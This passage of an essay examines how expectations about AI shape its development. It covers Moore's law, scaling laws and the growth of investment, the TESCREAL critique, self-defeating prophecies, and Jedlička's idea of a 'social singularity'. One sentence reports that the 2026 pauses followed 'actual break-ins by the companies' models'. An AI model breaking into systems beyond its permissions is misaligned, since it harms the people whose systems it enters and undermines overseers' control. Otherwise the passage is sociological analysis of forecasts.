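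But expectation cannot be the whole explanation. The number of components on a chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1965, before Moore had published any forecast. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents the view that the trend lies in the technology itself, since solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also become cheaper at an exponential rate. On this view, Soviet engineers with no contact with the West would have found the same path, though perhaps at a different pace. Expectation was also not enough to keep Intel on schedule. The company planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometre process from about 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019.

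Moore's law also has a less impressive record than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) finds that its performance does not match the praise for it as an industry's "only stable ruler", and IEEE Spectrum notes that people have repeatedly reformulated it to keep it accurate. The shared forecast probably made progress steadier and helped suppliers to be ready at the same time, but it could not enable the industry to meet an unattainable target.

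### From promise to obligation

In *Promising technology* (1993), Harro van Lente argued that promises about technology turn into requirements. If a laboratory promises a battery that stores twice as much energy as existing ones, a ministry might fund the research and a carmaker might design a car around the promised battery. The laboratory then has to deliver, and other battery makers have to match it or explain why they can't.

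One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had developed an analogue system, and in 1986 European companies and governments began work on a rival one. They abandoned it in 1993, after American engineers showed that digital transmission was practical. Viewers eventually got high-definition television, but not the version Europe had paid for. People had been obliged to work on the technology because of its promise, even though success was not guaranteed.

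Promises have more influence when a whole country shares them. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a publicly shared picture of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes what people want and what they think the state should do about it.

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a dangerous technology that the state would keep under control, while Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. American power companies ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, while South Korea kept building them. The two imaginaries explain only part of this difference, because costs and accidents also contributed.

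Jedlička sees competing imaginaries in the public dispute about AI, in which some people expect abundance and others extinction. A government that expects abundance has a reason to fund data centres, and one that expects extinction has a reason to restrict them.

### Money, computing power and the curve

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developers use more computing power to train it. Such a curve gives investors a rough idea of what the next purchase of chips will achieve. It can therefore become part of a loop:

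1. A measured curve persuades investors that more computing will produce better models.
2. Investors pay for chips and data centres.
3. Developers use them to train larger models and run more experiments.
4. The new models extend the curve, which attracts more money.

After first-quarter results in 2026, *Tom's Hardware* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of 2025. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Fortune*, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

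Rising budgets can account for much of the growth in computing, as a rough calculation shows. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for graphics processors, a constant budget buys 32 per cent more computing each year. A budget that grows by 77 per cent buys 1.77 × 1.32, or 2.3 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of that growth comes from the extra money. If investors lost confidence and budgets stopped growing, annual computing purchases would rise by only 32 per cent instead of more than doubling. Budgets cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because by 2030 the four companies would be spending $7.1 trillion a year, more than a fifth of what the United States now produces.

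These figures do not show that belief in a singularity drives the spending, because companies would also build data centres if they had enough paying customers. If the equipment lasts five years, recovering $725 billion takes $145 billion a year in revenue, before electricity, wages or profit. If the new equipment soon earned this much from existing kinds of customers, ordinary demand would be enough to explain the spending.

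Biggs describes how economic historians look for panics among bank failures. They first try to predict the failures from the banks' accounts and outside shocks, and consider panic plausible only for those they cannot predict. An economist could likewise predict each company's AI spending from its AI revenue, signed orders and how fully customers use its existing data centres. If spending rose far above the prediction, or kept rising while data centres stood idle, belief would be the better explanation.

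Signed orders can be misleading evidence of demand, however. If a cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers, the order partly reflects the investor's own belief. In the investment bubbles Biggs describes, money from later investors pays the returns of earlier ones, and those returns attract more investors. Payments from people who use AI in their work are better evidence.

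Events that change expectations but not revenue provide another test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, although its sales had not changed. Investors' beliefs clearly affected its share price, but Alphabet and Amazon did not follow the market and announced large increases in spending within two weeks.

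Meta provides more direct evidence. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly for superintelligence was the greater risk. This fits the pressure to be first that Fisher and Severini trace to belief in a coming transformation. Zuckerberg has reasons to make heavy spending sound far-sighted, but Meta would not need this argument if it were planning only for present customers.

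Even a forecast that attracts enormous investment can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and American officials repeated a claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual rate. Companies laid far more cable than their customers needed, and several went bankrupt.

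Their money could pay for cable but could not create the traffic to fill it. Investment in AI can likewise buy computing power and, so far, better models, but it cannot make hospitals and factories reorganise around them. The loop is therefore more likely to fulfil forecasts about what machines can do than forecasts about how far they will change society.

### Whom the expectation serves

Some critics are less interested in whether the forecast is right than in who gains from it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known argument of this kind in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

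- transhumanism;
- Extropianism;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with technology;
- rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason;
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements' shared hopes motivate the race to build general AI. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction help companies gather power and avoid responsibility for harm they already cause. They want developers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because engineers can test them against clear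 standards.

A 2020 essay in Current Affairs asked whose interests superintelligent machines would serve. It found that writers on superintelligence had little to say about capitalism or about software that discriminates against women and minorities. It also presented Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as thinking superintelligence was a minimal concern. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn about it, so the essay's appeal to expert opinion is now much weaker, though its question about interests remains.

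James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument by Torres, called it a conspiracy theory that overlooks the left-wing tradition in futurism and lumps together philosophies that contradict each other. Ozy Brennan also objected to treating the seven groups as a single movement, in a 2024 article for the magazine *Asterisk*. Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum in the early twentieth century, including the socialist Sidney Webb, so a historical link to it does not show what someone believes today.

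The grouping also hides how differently the movements' forecasts lead people to act. Kurzweil's forecasts attract people to AI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. But Gebru and Torres are right that the groups have shared people and money. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became an early investor. Expectations of a singularity helped the company raise money, even though people at the conference disagreed about whether a singularity would be good.

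An October 2026 essay in Prospect discusses who counts as an expert on these questions. It responds to the publicity around Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The essay criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build AI know best and for treating outside critics as mere sceptics. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants "many different kinds of expertise", and Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, who argues that rules written for "a future fantasy" do nothing about the power the companies have now.

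The complaint applies most strongly to step 5 of the trajectory argument. People who train language models have no special knowledge of labour markets, elections or how hospitals adopt new equipment, though they may know more than anyone else about whether a model can improve its own training. Prospect also suggests that optimists and pessimists in the industry both advertise the technology's power. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't explain Coxon's case well, since he gave up his job.

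Every side in the debate can accuse the others of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI, who says that some chief executives warn of danger because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen himself would profit from lighter regulation. A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check the evidence for it, but does not show that the claim is false. If it did, nearly everyone in the debate would be wrong, including people who hold opposite views.

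A self-fulfilling forecast still comes true. The depositors in Merton's bank lost real money, although the rumour was false when it began. If belief in superintelligence attracts the money that produces it, the machines will be as capable as if nobody had predicted them. But the critics' argument does weaken the claim that the outcome was inevitable. If a different belief would have led to a different outcome, people could have chosen differently, which contradicts the claim in step 5 that society cannot stop the process.

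### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails to come true because it changes how people behave. People who issue warnings often hope for this, but success is hard to prove. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few problems, so people still disagree about whether the warning worked or had been exaggerated.

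A forecaster can sometimes allow for the response. Suppose that a disaster has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody predicts it, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point:

actual chance = 60 − 0.5 × published forecast

If the forecaster publishes 60 per cent, the chance falls to 30 per cent and she is wrong, but if she publishes 40 per cent, it falls to 40 per cent and she is right. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under fairly general conditions there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it. The main condition is that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

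The method fails if the forecast and the response are both all or nothing. Suppose governments would ban advanced AI if told that a singularity was certain, and the ban would prevent it. If told that there would be no singularity, they would allow advanced AI, and one would occur. Either forecast would prove false once announced. Even when forecasts and responses can vary by degree, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and nobody knows that for AI.

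A warning can also encourage what it is meant to prevent. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up general AI, because he had interested many people in it and helped DeepMind find funding. Investors who heard that a machine might become powerful enough to threaten humanity could infer that it might also be extremely valuable.

### A social break before the technical one

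Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. It could happen before any technical threshold is reached, or even if none ever is. He proposed the idea in response to scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out resistance that could slow it. The table lists the mechanisms he thinks are missing.

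| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they think AI is doing, whether or not they are right | The public blames AI for job losses that bad management caused |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | Supporters and opponents organise against each other | People whose jobs depend on AI companies oppose people who have lost work to AI |
| Lock-in | An early decision becomes hard to reverse | Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks |
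| Divergence between countries | Different institutions lead to different rules and speeds of adoption | The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States |
| Attachment and resistance | Some people bond with AI systems, while others feel that their freedom is under threat | Children in one study bonded with home robots within days |

Jedlička expects these mechanisms to interact, so that AI's development could branch or reverse. If opposition became strong enough to stop that development, the idea of a technological singularity would have been self-defeating. He also allows that people may ignore the warnings and the singularity may follow, or that governments may suppress the opposition and strengthen the existing order.

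Several of the mechanisms can operate without anyone expecting a singularity. American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 wanted rules for software that already existed, and a child can become attached to a robot without thinking about superintelligence. The pauses of 2026 followed actual break-ins by the companies' models. All of these can change how people develop or use AI, but by Jedlička's definition, only responses to the expected threshold belong to a social singularity.

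It is also unclear how large a response has to be to count as a social singularity. Jedlička says that one begins when anticipatory responses are powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, and that protest or delay alone is not enough. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody was known to have been harmed. The next year, scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and the work resumed. Their fears changed how the technology developed, but society went on much as before.

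Investment raises the same difficulty. If expectations of superintelligence account for even part of the companies' spending, they have already redirected AI's development by speeding it up. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that the social singularity may have begun, as an investment boom rather than a revolt. The concept is hard to refute because it covers events as different as a scientific conference, an investment boom and a revolution.

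Jedlička acknowledges that he has not built a complete predictive model and leaves later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. A testable version of his argument would have to name the response, its size and a deadline. For example, it might predict that once most people in a democracy expect superhuman AI within ten years, their government will impose a binding limit on the training of large models within five years. Researchers could then compare countries that use the same models but have different expectations. They would also have to check whether the laws followed changes in expectation or came only after accidents and job losses, which would make them an ordinary reaction to harm.

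His criticism of the gradual scenarios does not depend on such a test. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Anyone who forecasts that millions of people will lose their work and influence without organised resistance has to explain why they would be more passive than these workers were. Neither group stopped mechanisation, however, so these precedents do not show that resistance would succeed.
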